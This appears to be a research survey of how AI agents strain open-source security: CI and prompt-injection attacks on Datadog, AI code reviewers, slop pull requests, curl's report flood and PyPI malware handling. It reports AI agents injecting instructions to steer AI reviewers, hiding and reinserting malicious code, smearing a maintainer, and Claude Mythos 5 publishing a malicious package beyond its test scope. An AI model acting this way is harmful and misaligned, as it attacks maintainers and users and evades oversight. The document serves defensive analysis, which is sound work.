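Eighteen minutes after the first pull request, the agent opened a second one with the same aim. This time the command ran, and the agent used its access to push a harmless commit to a new branch. BewAIre flagged this pull request too.

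BewAIre was right both times, but even its very fast alerts could not stop a command that ran within seconds. The first alert came more than 17 minutes before the successful second attempt, which would probably have failed if the alert had automatically paused the vulnerable job. Datadog merged a fix at 4:28 that afternoon, about 11 hours after the first pull request.

The company's permission rules limited the damage. The job could write to the repository, but organisation-wide rules stopped anyone from changing the main branch without a pull request and stopped automated jobs from creating or approving one. The agent also could not alter version tags, and the job had no access to critical secrets such as publishing keys.

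Later that morning, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in the repository of Datadog's main product. Both contained prompt injections aimed at a job that uses Claude to assign new issues to teams. One instructed Claude to label every open issue and referred to defensive instructions in the job's prompt, which its author evidently knew about. The other instructed Claude to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. Claude recognised both attempts and ignored them. Hamsen and colleagues found that even a successful injection could not have reached sensitive secrets or added code to the repository.

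### Signals that failed and checks that held

Maintainers often judge a pull request partly by whether it fixes something, whether the tests pass, who sent it and what other people think of it. In the July incident, one agent could produce most of these signals itself.

The bug fix gave the maintainer a good reason to accept the change but didn't show whether the rest of it was safe. Passing tests gave little assurance, because some of the malware was written to stay inactive while they ran. The agent could also answer objections immediately and at length, so a contributor's willingness to discuss a change is no longer much evidence of good faith.

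Endorsements from strangers are now close to worthless as evidence of safety. A favourable review used to suggest that a second person had spent time on the code, but an agent now needs only a new account to produce one, and can produce ten almost as easily. A maintainer can still give weight to an endorsement from someone who worked on the project before the pull request, if that person still controls their account.

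An account's history is also weaker evidence than it looks. After Demir challenged the July agent, it edited its posts and rewrote its commits, so a maintainer who arrived later would have seen a tidier record. Copies an attacker cannot edit, such as email notifications, are therefore worth keeping. Even a long history does not guarantee safety, because an agent that finds a working token can take over someone else's account.

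False accounts may still be detectable as a group. In July, two accounts with invented identities both pressed for the same pull request. An account whose only interest is one stranger's change is suspicious, and several such accounts are much more so, especially if they are all new. Nobody reported that this pattern exposed the July agent, and it isn't proof on its own, because a popular project attracts many honest newcomers and a widespread bug will bring several of them to the same thread. The pattern is a good reason to discount the endorsements and read the code more carefully, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone.

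Examining the change itself did work. Reviewers need to read the raw text of the full change, including parts that people normally skip, because the attack at Datadog was in a file name and the one on myPhotos was in text that the web page did not display. They also need to check again after every update. According to XenoSpectrum, the July agent removed the malicious code when challenged and then tried to put it back, so an approval is valid only for the exact version that someone read.

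Running the code in isolation gave Demir evidence that did not depend on anyone's claims. But a run that shows nothing harmful proves little if the code can detect a test environment. If the container has internet access, an attacker may gain control of it, as briefly happened to Demir, but without access, malware that downloads its harmful part later may appear to do nothing. The safest place to run the code is a disposable machine with no passwords, tokens or personal files, whether or not it is online.

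Projects can apply the same principle to their build pipelines by keeping secrets away from any job that handles a stranger's code. This protection works even when detection fails or comes too late. Datadog's pipeline ran the attacker's command, but the command could steal or change little. GitHub's own systems had similar protection during the July test, when an agent placed malicious package files in repositories processed by Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies. The code ran in at least 53 of GitHub's containers, but Gooding reports that the institute found no sign that it escaped from them.

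Isolated testing and careful reading still require someone with the time to do them. Demir was a volunteer who investigated another person's project and kept going after two accounts told him he was wrong. Few projects can expect that effort for every pull request, which is largely why people are interested in having an AI system read them first.

### AI reviewers and their weaknesses

AI reviewers are already common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents between January 2024 and April 2026, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had received at least one AI review. The number of AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. These counts are minimums because they depend on signatures to identify AI activity. Some of the AI-reviewed pull requests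 probably also had a human reviewer, but the data could not show this.

In most cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. This happened in 208,145 pull requests, while 45,269 had a reviewer from a different product; some had both kinds of reviewer. GitHub's Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the reviewed pull requests it had written.

An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not test this because they did not know which pull requests contained defects or which models the products used. Two products may run on the same model, and one product may use several, so choosing a reviewer from another company does not guarantee a different model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known bugs and security flaws in realistic pull requests, then comparing how many are caught by reviewers running on the coding agent's model, a related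 model and an independent model.

The study measured how quickly the reviewers responded, but not whether their reviews were right. The median time to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. At these speeds, a review can help a maintainer who looks at the pull request later in the day, but it comes too late to protect a build pipeline from a command that runs in 17 seconds, unless the pipeline waits for the review.

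AI reviewers can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic reviews the code of its own coding agent. Claude now writes about 90% of that code. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team combines AI reviewers with automated checks and asks for human approval depending on the risk.

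The evidence on malicious code is encouraging but limited. BewAIre flagged both of hackerbot-claw's pull requests to Datadog, and Claude helped Demir with his check. But hackerbot-claw made little effort to hide its actions, whereas the July malware came inside a plausible fix. Hamsen and colleagues do not report how many attacks BewAIre misses or how many false alarms it raises. With 10,000 pull requests a week, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give the security team about 100 harmless changes to investigate each week.

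An attacker can also target an AI reviewer. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reviews as text, and it cannot always tell them apart, so whoever writes the pull request can try to give it orders in a code comment, a description or a file name. Agents already try this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions. According to XenoSpectrum, in five of the eight runs other than the main one, the agent anticipated an AI code reviewer and tried to plant instructions to steer it. A public CLAUDE.md file may attract such attempts. Mythos 5 inferred from the one in the July repository that an AI agent would read what it wrote there.

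Newer models resist prompt injection better, but not completely. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who gets 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6. The chance is 40.7% for the older Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% after only ten attempts for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the Opus figure would mean about one success in 400 attempts. That rate may be tolerable for a single project, but more than 10,000 public workflows were using Anthropic's GitHub tool for running Claude, and at that rate one attempt on each of 10,000 workflows would produce about 24 successes.

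The harm from a successful injection depends on what the reviewer can do. If it can only raise an alarm, the attacker avoids the alarm, but the change still goes through human review. If its approval is enough to merge a change, the attacker can get malicious code merged. A reviewer that holds secrets or can run any command may be a more useful target than the code it reviews.

Hamsen and colleagues recommend restricting the model as well as choosing a recent one. A project should put a stranger's text in a separate file instead of pasting it into the prompt, and let the model use only the tools it needs. It should run the model in a step without access to sensitive secrets. It should also check the model's output, because an attacker may have influenced it. In their example, a model sorts pull requests into three categories, and the next step rejects any answer that is not one of the three.

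## Limiting floods of agent contributions

A flood of submissions, even harmless ones, uses up the hours volunteers need for careful reading and testing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had labelled as AI slop, meaning low-value work generated by AI. Maintainers gave possible malice as a reason for only three.

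### Review as a queue

Suppose a project receives *a* submissions a week, each takes *h* hours to review, and its volunteers have *c* hours a week. They can review *c/h* submissions a week. If more than that arrive, the backlog grows every week by

a − c/h

Christopher Robinson estimated that each security report takes two to eight hours to handle, Axios reported in March 2026. At that rate, a flood of reports can quickly overwhelm a project. For example, volunteers who have 20 hours a week and need four hours per report can handle five reports a week. If they usually get three, they have eight hours to spare. A burst of 200 reports would add 800 hours of work, which would take them 100 weeks to clear even if arrivals dropped straight back to three a week. If arrivals settled at ten a week instead, the backlog would keep growing by five reports a week.

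A real flaw reported in the middle of that batch would wait about a year, because nobody can tell it is real until they read the report. More reviewers would help, but few projects have any to add. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, said in a talk that the median number of maintainers per project is one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

### curl and its bug bounty

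curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with up to 30 billion installations. In April 2019 it began a bug bounty, which paid people between $500 and $10,000 for reporting a real security flaw. In the bounty's seventh year, Stenberg put the load at three or four reports a week, for a security team of seven.

About one report in six used to describe a real flaw, but Stenberg estimated that by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. If a report takes four hours of work on average, finding one real flaw had gone from 24 hours of work to between 80 and 120. Some of the false reports were elaborate. One from May 2025 described an attack on a function that curl does not contain, and included a faked debugging session as evidence.

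Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty and filter the reports. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026.

Reports then fell sharply, according to *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub at the same time, so the drop may have had more than one cause. Money cannot explain every flood, because someone in the audience at Stenberg's talk came from a project that had never paid a bounty and had seen a 600% increase.

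curl went back to HackerOne in March, still without rewards, and the reports came back too. This time they were good. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, about what it had been before the flood, and the volume at double the 2025 rate. When someone asked what curl had done to improve them, Stenberg's account, bagder, replied that "the tooling changed".

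By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day. On one Thursday that month it received 18, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. At Robinson's two to eight hours each, even seven reports a week would take 14 to 56 hours. Good reports may take longer than bad ones, because after confirming a flaw the team has to write a patch, work out which versions are affected and publish an advisory. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost every working day on this work and feared for the team's health.

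curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. A pause like this gives maintainers a rest, but it can leave a serious flaw unfixed. On 15 September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours, but if the same report had arrived in early July, it would have waited until August.

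Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them. More than 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that each report takes as much work as before, and that attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. The project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

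The new arrangement was soon tested on 5 November, when Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg posted them over several days to avoid overloading the team. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the last had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. By then, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for 2026.

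### What maintainers call slop

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, well-established GitHub projects for pull requests titled or labeled as slop, AI spam or something similar. They found 13 opened in September 2025, 50 in October and 342 in May 2026, and the monthly number stayed above 320 through July.

All 1,786 pull requests went to 76 projects, and two projects received 42% of them: Transformers, Hugging Face's library for AI models, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. Half of the affected projects had four or fewer. The true numbers are certainly higher, since the count misses projects that close such pull requests without using these words. Part of the rise may also come from the word "slop" becoming more common.

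Most of these pull requests are small. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, and a large study from before AI coding tools also found a median of two files. Two-thirds linked to an issue, so a rule requiring a linked issue would have let most of them through. Maintainers closed nearly all of them, typically within about six and a half hours, and merged 11. That merge rate is weak evidence about AI-assisted code in general, because maintainers usually apply the label to work they have decided to reject.

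In 439 cases the maintainer gave no reason for closing the contribution. The most common stated reasons were that it broke the project's AI policy (141), made no sense (122) or looked AI-generated (117). Raskin and colleagues suspect that fatigue explains much of the silence, though some projects may have a policy of not replying. Closing without comment takes the least effort of any review, but it leaves an honest beginner with no idea what to do differently.

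### Kai Gritun and the value of a track record

A maintainer who cannot read everything will start with contributions from people who have done good work elsewhere. An agent can quickly acquire that kind of record. One agent, using the name Kai Gritun, joined GitHub on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. Twenty-two projects accepted its work, for a total of 23 commits. The projects it sent pull requests to included Nx, a widely used build tool, and Cloudflare's software development kit.

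Kai Gritun's profile did not identify it as an AI agent. Nolan Lawson, an open-source maintainer, learned that it was one only because the agent emailed to offer its services. It cited its merged pull requests as credentials and offered to "start small to prove quality".

Maintainers in 22 projects accepted Kai Gritun's code, and they may well have been right to. But the next maintainer may take those merges as a sign that the account can be trusted. A list of merged pull requests used to represent months of work, so it was hard to fake and its owner had something to lose. An agent can now build one in a fortnight and abandon it just as easily. Each merge is evidence that one small change was acceptable, but not good evidence of what the account will do once a project gives it more trust. Because Kai Gritun sent most projects only one pull request, no single project could see the pattern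 from its own records.

A contribution history can be faked. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral*, maintainers of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, saw people copy other contributors' pull requests to build up a history. Account age is not a safe substitute for contribution history. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, describes a contributor who was almost inactive on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks before sending three pull requests written by Claude.

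### What the filters block, and what they cost

Stenberg told the audience that every way of limiting reports also makes it harder to report a real problem. The filters for code likewise make it harder to contribute good code, some much more than others.

The mildest limit is GitHub's cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open in a project. It stops one account from overwhelming a maintainer, while a productive newcomer only has to wait. But most of the slop that Raskin and colleagues found did not come from a few prolific accounts. In Click, 256 accounts opened the 291 flagged pull requests. Even a lifetime limit of one pull request per account in each project would have blocked at most 35 of them, and at most about a third of the flagged pull requests in the whole study. It would have blocked at most eight of Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests.

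A project that accepts pull requests only from collaborators, or turns them off, blocks all pull requests from outsiders, including fixes from its users. It also removes the usual way for an outsider to become a maintainer. Neither setting reduces other kinds of submission, so neither would have helped curl, which was flooded with security reports.

A less drastic measure is to require an existing member to vouch for each new contributor, as the terminal program Ghostty does. This keeps out unknown accounts, however impressive their profiles, but also capable people who don't know any members. Members have to spend time getting to know applicants, and a vouch is only as reliable as the judgement of the member who gives it. If projects accepted one another's vouches, Kai Gritun could have asked for one at any of 22 projects.

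Disclosure rules are easy for honest contributors to follow, but they block very little. Contributors disclosed AI use at the start in only 13.9% of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, has rules on disclosure and human oversight, yet LinuxSecurity concluded from an incident there that such policies "cannot force honesty". The rules may even discourage disclosure if maintainers treat disclosed work more harshly. But they help maintainers decide how closely to read the work of people who comply, and give them a clear reason to close a pull request when they find undisclosed AI use.

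Some projects, including Click, ban AI-generated contributions, and so does the hosting site Codeberg in its terms of service. A ban lets maintainers close obvious cases without explaining what is wrong with the code. It deters people who follow rules, including some who would have sent good work. For everyone else, enforcement depends on maintainers detecting AI-generated code, and those who judge by appearances will sometimes accuse a person who wrote the code unaided. In the study, 4.1% of contributors protested. This figure is a weak guide to the number of mistaken accusations, since a wrongly accused newcomer may leave without protesting.

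### Projects that use their own agents

A few projects have decided that if an agent writes the code, it should be the maintainers' own agent. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. The drawing tool tldraw also refuses outside code. Users can still report problems or suggest solutions, but the maintainers' agents write the change.

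Vercel, a web hosting company, did something similar for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. In late June 2026, the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up separate agents to reproduce bugs, fix them and review the fixes. Four weeks later, by Vercel's count, these agents were writing 25 to 35% of the pull requests it merged and closing 70 to 80% of issues. Lars Grammel, an engineer there, argues that a team can learn to trust an agent if it controls the agent's instructions and knows its past results, neither of which is true of a stranger's agent.

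This reduces the hours each submission takes, while the other filters save no time on submissions that pass them. But someone has to pay for the agents and maintain them, which may be easier for a company like Vercel than for a lone volunteer. The agents also read text from strangers, so they need the same protection against prompt injection as an AI reviewer. Vercel's figures measure how much work its agents got through, not how many of the fixes were right.

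Human attention can still run short. In *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026), for example, a maintainer describes using an agent on 20 packages written in the programming language Perl. The maintainer reports reviewing and merging all 575 pull requests, and finding security holes and bugs that had gone unfixed for years. That is about 27 a day, or less than 18 minutes each in an eight-hour day with no days off, which may be enough for small fixes.

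### Judging the sender or the code

Neil closed three pull requests from the dormant account without replying. Their corrections to spelling and grammar in code comments were right and harmless, but they did not improve the software, and Neil did not want people to earn a place on the contributor list by asking an AI agent to fix typos. Neil admits that this may have been unreasonable.

People who would judge contributions only by their code have a good case. A correct fix is equally useful to users whoever sent it, and a maintainer who guesses at motives will sometimes guess wrong. Willison reports that after a maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent accused the maintainer of prejudice in a blog post.

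Judging contributions by their sender hurts newcomers most, because they have no track record. In the Transformers project, an automated check flags pull requests from new accounts. Across the study, maintainers cited the author's profile as a reason in 82 cases. Raskin and colleagues also cite an analysis of 294 repositories in which merge rates fell for one-time contributors relative to others. Those contributors presumably included beginners as well as people sending slop.

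One argument for considering who sent a contribution is that reading the code takes the most time, so a maintainer with 200 pull requests and 20 hours needs some way to choose before reading. Another is that somebody has to answer questions about the contribution and perhaps fix it next year. Many projects also set aside easy tasks for beginners in the hope that some will stay, and an agent that completes such a task in minutes defeats its purpose. The Matplotlib task that MJ Rathbun took was labeled "Good first issue".

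How much it should matter who sent a change therefore depends on what the change is. A maintainer can test a two-line bug fix faster than they can check the contributor's history. For a new feature with thousands of lines, no quick test is enough, and it matters a lot whether the person behind it will still be involved in six months.

Projects can also ask for evidence that makes contributions easier to check. The curl project wants a short opening paragraph written by a human, a script that demonstrates the flaw, and if possible a patch. Stenberg says that a reporter's age, employer, experience and use of AI do not matter. A newcomer can meet these requirements without knowing anyone. A script is also harder to fake than a debugging session, such as the one faked in 2025, because the team can run it.

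Agents can meet most of these demands too. The 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner came with scripts, and many had patches, but most of the fixes still took human work. curl had still not fixed eleven of the bugs when Stenberg wrote about the reports later in November. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a group of computing experts think AI submissions may improve, but warn that a human will still have to assess the extra volume.

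## Finding and removing harmful packages from registries

A registry like PyPI publishes packages before checking them, so the damage from a harmful package depends on how quickly somebody notices and blocks it and how many people install it in the meantime. A maintainer, by contrast, can leave a suspicious pull request open for a week without putting users at risk.

### From upload to first report

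PyPI mostly checks the form of uploads. It rejects files that break packaging standards, partly because two programs might otherwise read the same file differently. These checks don't cover what the code is meant to do.

PyPI also checks accounts. Since the beginning of 2024, it has required anyone who publishes a package to use two-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. It also screens email addresses. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a campaign whose organisers seem to have created many accounts, confirmed that they worked, and then used them all at once. PyPI responded by refusing new registrations from the organisers' email provider, which also kept out that provider's honest customers. It has since lifted a similar ban on Outlook and Hotmail addresses because a better check now rejects individual addresses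 it identifies as disposable.

PyPI first heard about the 2025 campaign from a user whose AI model had recommended a package that did not exist. Attackers can register package names that language models tend to invent, a technique called slopsquatting.

Volunteers and security companies scan new PyPI packages for malware without pay from PyPI. In Talk Python's *Security of everything at PyCon 2026*, Mike Fiedler, PyPI's safety and security engineer, singled out Kamil Mankowski, a volunteer in Austria whose tools often report malicious packages within 30 minutes of release and have so far raised no false alarms.

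Ordinary users had to report malware by email until PyPI introduced a report button (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Only logged-in users can see the button, so that PyPI can track reports and prevent abuse.

PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and handled 66% of them within four hours and 92% within 24 hours (PyPI, 2025). Roughly 160 reports took more than a day. These times exclude how long a package was available before somebody reported it.

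### Quarantine, yanking and deletion

Once a report looks credible, the registry has to decide how much to block. PyPI has three main tools.

| Action | Who can take it | What it covers | Can people still install it? | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yank | Owner | A release or file | Yes, by asking for that exact version | Yes |
| Quarantine | Administrator, or the system after trusted reports | The whole project | No | Yes |
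| Delete | Owner or administrator | A file, release or project | No | Almost never |

Yanking is appropriate for a release with an accidental bug but not for malware, because installers skip a yanked release only when they choose the version themselves. Anyone who had pinned the bad version would still receive it.

Administrators can examine a quarantined project before deleting or clearing it. They can also put a cleared project back into quarantine, though PyPI expected this to be rare. Deletion often includes a ban on reusing the project's name, so that nobody can upload another harmful package under it.

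Since August 2025, PyPI has published each project's status (active, archived or quarantined) in a standard form that installers can read automatically (PyPI, 2025). An installer can use this to tell users that a package is quarantined instead of just failing to find it. Archived projects remain installable, but their owners expect no more updates.

Administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months after the quarantine feature went into use in August 2024. They restored only one, whose owner had broken the rules by obfuscating the code and then corrected the violation. Almost all the reports they acted on were therefore right, although people had chosen those cases by hand.

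Quarantine blocks every release of a project. This doesn't harm users when a new project contains only malware, but when attackers add a bad release to a popular project, quarantine blocks the good releases too. PyPI knew this when it designed the feature and accepted it as a rare case. Most malware on PyPI still arrives in new projects, but in March 2026 attackers added malware to LiteLLM, a very popular package, and quarantine made the whole package unavailable to everyone.

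### Who can trigger a quarantine

Because PyPI had a small staff, a malicious package uploaded on a Saturday night could stay up until someone was awake to remove it. In 2024, PyPI planned to quarantine a project automatically after "enough credible reports". One proposal required two reports, at least one of them from an approved security researcher, whom PyPI called an observer, so reports from ordinary users alone could not trigger a quarantine.

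PyPI now quarantines packages automatically, but it has described the system only in outline. Reports from trusted reporters carry extra weight, and PyPI quarantines a package when its reports carry enough weight. Fiedler said that PyPI gives this extra weight to people with an almost perfect record, and that a human reviews each case after the quarantine. The 2024 combinations show the reasoning behind the system, but the current thresholds may differ.

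Automatic quarantine can still be slow. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM also published malware in another established package, telnyx. According to PyPI, the automatic system quarantined telnyx 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for LiteLLM. The system most likely had to wait for another trusted report. A lower threshold would have been faster, but would also make it easier for one mistaken or compromised reporter to block a package that thousands of companies use.

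After quarantining a project, administrators have to find out whether it was malicious from the start or a legitimate project that attackers took over. They can delete a malicious project. If attackers took over a legitimate one, PyPI's staff work with its maintainers to remove the bad releases, replace the stolen credentials and secure the publishing process before people can install it again.

The last step is to publish an advisory to warn people who installed the package. LiteLLM and telnyx each received one in a database of Python security advisories. The better-known CVE system, which numbers software vulnerabilities, suits malware less well. Seth Larson, the Python Software Foundation's security developer-in-residence, pointed out that a vulnerability is a flaw in legitimate software, whereas a malicious package works as its author intended. Giving every such package a CVE number could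 add millions of records.

### Claude Mythos 5 publishes a package

In 2026, an AI agent's actions tested this process without its operator's knowledge. Anthropic was evaluating the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 in an environment built by Irregular, a company that makes such tests. The agent had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve secret text. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

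In a test, an agent found a document telling a fictional company's new programmers to install a certain Python package. PyPI had no package of that name, so the agent planned to publish a malicious one and wait for the company's machines to install it. The test's designers may even have intended this solution, but on a simulated registry.

PyPI's account checks slowed the agent down considerably. It needed an email address to register, and most email providers required a phone number. It looked for free phone services, then for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, and failed at both. It then found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The agent settled on its plan within its first 70 actions, but did not publish the package until about action 1,400 of 1,881. PyPI's newer email check is aimed at disposable addresses and might have blocked the one the agent used, although an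 agent willing to take a thousand actions to register might well have found another provider.

Fifteen real systems installed the package, including one belonging to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) suggests that this scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The malicious code sent the scanner's credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the company's live database.

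Anthropic first reported, on 30 July, that the package was online for roughly an hour. In a longer assessment in September, it said that PyPI removed the package within an hour and that the agent published three versions. Anthropic also now believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors who were scanning new packages on purpose. No ordinary user seems to have installed the package, which only a fictional company had any reason to want. But one of the security vendors became a victim because its scanner had credentials that the code it was testing could reach.

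Anthropic wrote in July that PyPI's own security systems had removed the package automatically. Given how PyPI works, this was probably an automatic quarantine triggered by outside scanners. If so, the response worked as designed, and it was faster than for either LiteLLM or telnyx. But it could not recover the stolen credentials, and it did not stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time. Blocking a package is therefore not enough if the same publisher can upload another.

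### Did the agent think it was in a simulation?

Early in the run, the agent wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided, on weak evidence, that the internet it had reached was simulated. It did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates, and it took a system date in 2026 as a sign that the scene was staged. When the scanners began to install its package, it described them as part of the exercise.

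In July, Anthropic largely accepted this reasoning and said that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September, the company withdrew that claim as too strong. Its researchers had shown other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run separately, and these copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the agent's reasoning clearly recognized evidence as coming from real systems in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

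The researchers also replayed the moment before the agent committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the agent acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

When the researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet, the agent never went ahead with the original upload, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Registries could try including a similar notice in their responses to new publishers, at almost no cost. The notice would not stop an operator who wants to attack, and it might affect a confused agent only briefly. In another experiment, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the agent immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the agent had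 read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The incident is poor evidence of how often registries will encounter such agents. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it includes in its public models, and it says the safeguards on a later model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the attack. In simulated versions of the scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not said when the upload happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) notes only that the earliest of the incidents disclosed in July dated from April.

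### What each minute costs

The Mythos 5 package and LiteLLM show how little the length of an exposure means by itself. If a release gets *r* downloads a minute, takes *d* minutes to be reported and another *q* minutes to be blocked, the number of downloads is approximately

r × (d + q)

For the malicious LiteLLM versions, *r* was about 780 downloads per minute. Mythos 5's package had 15 installs in about an hour, or about one every four minutes. Each minute of delay therefore allowed about 3,000 times as many downloads of LiteLLM as of Mythos 5's package.

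The first report on LiteLLM arrived after 79 minutes. Assuming a constant download rate, about 62,000 downloads had already happened by then. If PyPI had quarantined the package immediately after the report, it would have prevented about 56,000 more, slightly less than half of the total.

Earlier detection would have made a bigger difference. A trusted report after 30 minutes, Mankowski's usual time, and immediate quarantine would have limited downloads to about 23,500 instead of 119,000. These figures are rough because downloads vary with the time of day.

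Registries should handle reports about popular packages first. In 2025, PyPI dealt with two-thirds of its reports within four hours, which is a respectable time for an obscure new package. But at LiteLLM's rate, a package would be downloaded almost 190,000 times in four hours. Quarantining a popular package is also more disruptive if the report is wrong.

### IndonesianFoods and packages that do nothing

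Some packages are harmful even though they don't attack anyone. In November 2025, security researchers drew attention to IndonesianFoods, a spam campaign on npm whose package names combined Indonesian personal names with words for food. A script made up a name, filled in a template and published a new package every seven to ten seconds. There was no sign that an AI agent was choosing what to do.

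At one package every 7 to 10 seconds, a single script could publish about 8,600 to 12,300 packages a day, more than ten times the number of new projects added to all of PyPI daily.

Yet the campaign went unnoticed for about two years. Scanners mostly look for code that runs during installation, steals data or contacts a suspicious server, and these packages did none of that. Their publishing script ran only if somebody started it by hand. Scanning one package would have revealed only an apparently harmless template. The campaign seems to have been meant to collect cryptocurrency from tea, a scheme that rewards open-source projects according to how much other software depends on them. Many of the packages listed one another as dependencies, which made them look useful.

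The spam became obvious once researchers compared packages with one another. Amazon's security team searched for repeated code, similar names, circular dependencies and files that pointed to tea accounts. The team identified more than 150,000 packages in the wider token-farming campaign and passed them to the Open Source Security Foundation, which gave them public identifiers as malicious packages. npm could then remove them in bulk instead of reviewing them individually, which would have taken 2,500 hours at one minute each.

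Campaigns like this also distort the statistics, because they can greatly increase the number of malicious packages while hardly changing the danger to the average user. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* recorded 394,877 new malicious packages in that quarter and attributed the increase largely to one highly automated campaign. The timing suggests it was this one.

Limiting how many new packages an account may publish would be a more direct defence than better scanning. With a limit of 20 a day, for example, the spammer would have needed between 430 and 620 accounts to match the pace of one script. A spammer could get that many, as the organisers of PyPI's 2025 spam campaign had many accounts, so the limit would be only as effective as the checks on new accounts.

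### Waiting before installing

If scanners usually find malware within hours, users can protect themselves by waiting to install new releases until other people's scanners have checked them. Such a wait, like pnpm's 24 hours, is called a dependency cooldown. A one-day cooldown would have kept out both the LiteLLM malware and the telnyx malware, which was available for less than four hours.

Installers have quickly adopted cooldowns. *Alpha-Omega × Python Software Foundation (PyCon US 2026 Sponsor Presentation)* (Larson, 2026) reports that the Python installer uv has a cooldown setting, as does Python's standard installer, pip, from version 26.1. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* reports that GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits three days by default. Larson thinks cooldowns are especially useful to students and people who program alone, because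 they set the option once and then benefit from everyone else's scanning.

A cooldown also delays good releases, including urgent security fixes. Michael Kennedy, who hosts Talk Python, ran into this problem with a seven-day cooldown. Kennedy had also set up an automatic check that blocked the build if any package had a known vulnerability. When one package turned out to be vulnerable, the fixed version was too new to install and the old version failed the check. Kennedy had to add an exception by hand, and the list of exceptions kept growing.

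Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, mostly avoid this problem by letting security updates skip the cooldown. That requires a tool that can identify which releases fix a vulnerability. A plain installer may report that the fixed version does not exist, which is baffling to someone who has just read a warning to upgrade to it. Larson gave this as the main reason for not yet making cooldowns the default for all Python users.

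The trade-off may also be getting worse. Larson's presentation describes a rising number of vulnerability reports and a shrinking time before attackers exploit them. A three-day wait for a fix is much more dangerous when attackers can exploit the flaw in an afternoon than when they need a month.

If everybody waits before installing new releases, malware that ordinary users would have noticed can go unreported for longer. Some of the 13 users who reported LiteLLM might not have noticed anything if they had all been waiting three days. Scanners do not depend on ordinary users and download packages immediately, as happened with the Mythos 5 package. A cooldown gives people time to look for malware, so it works only when somebody is looking for the right thing. Waiting a week would not have kept out the IndonesianFoods packages, which had been on npm for up to two years.

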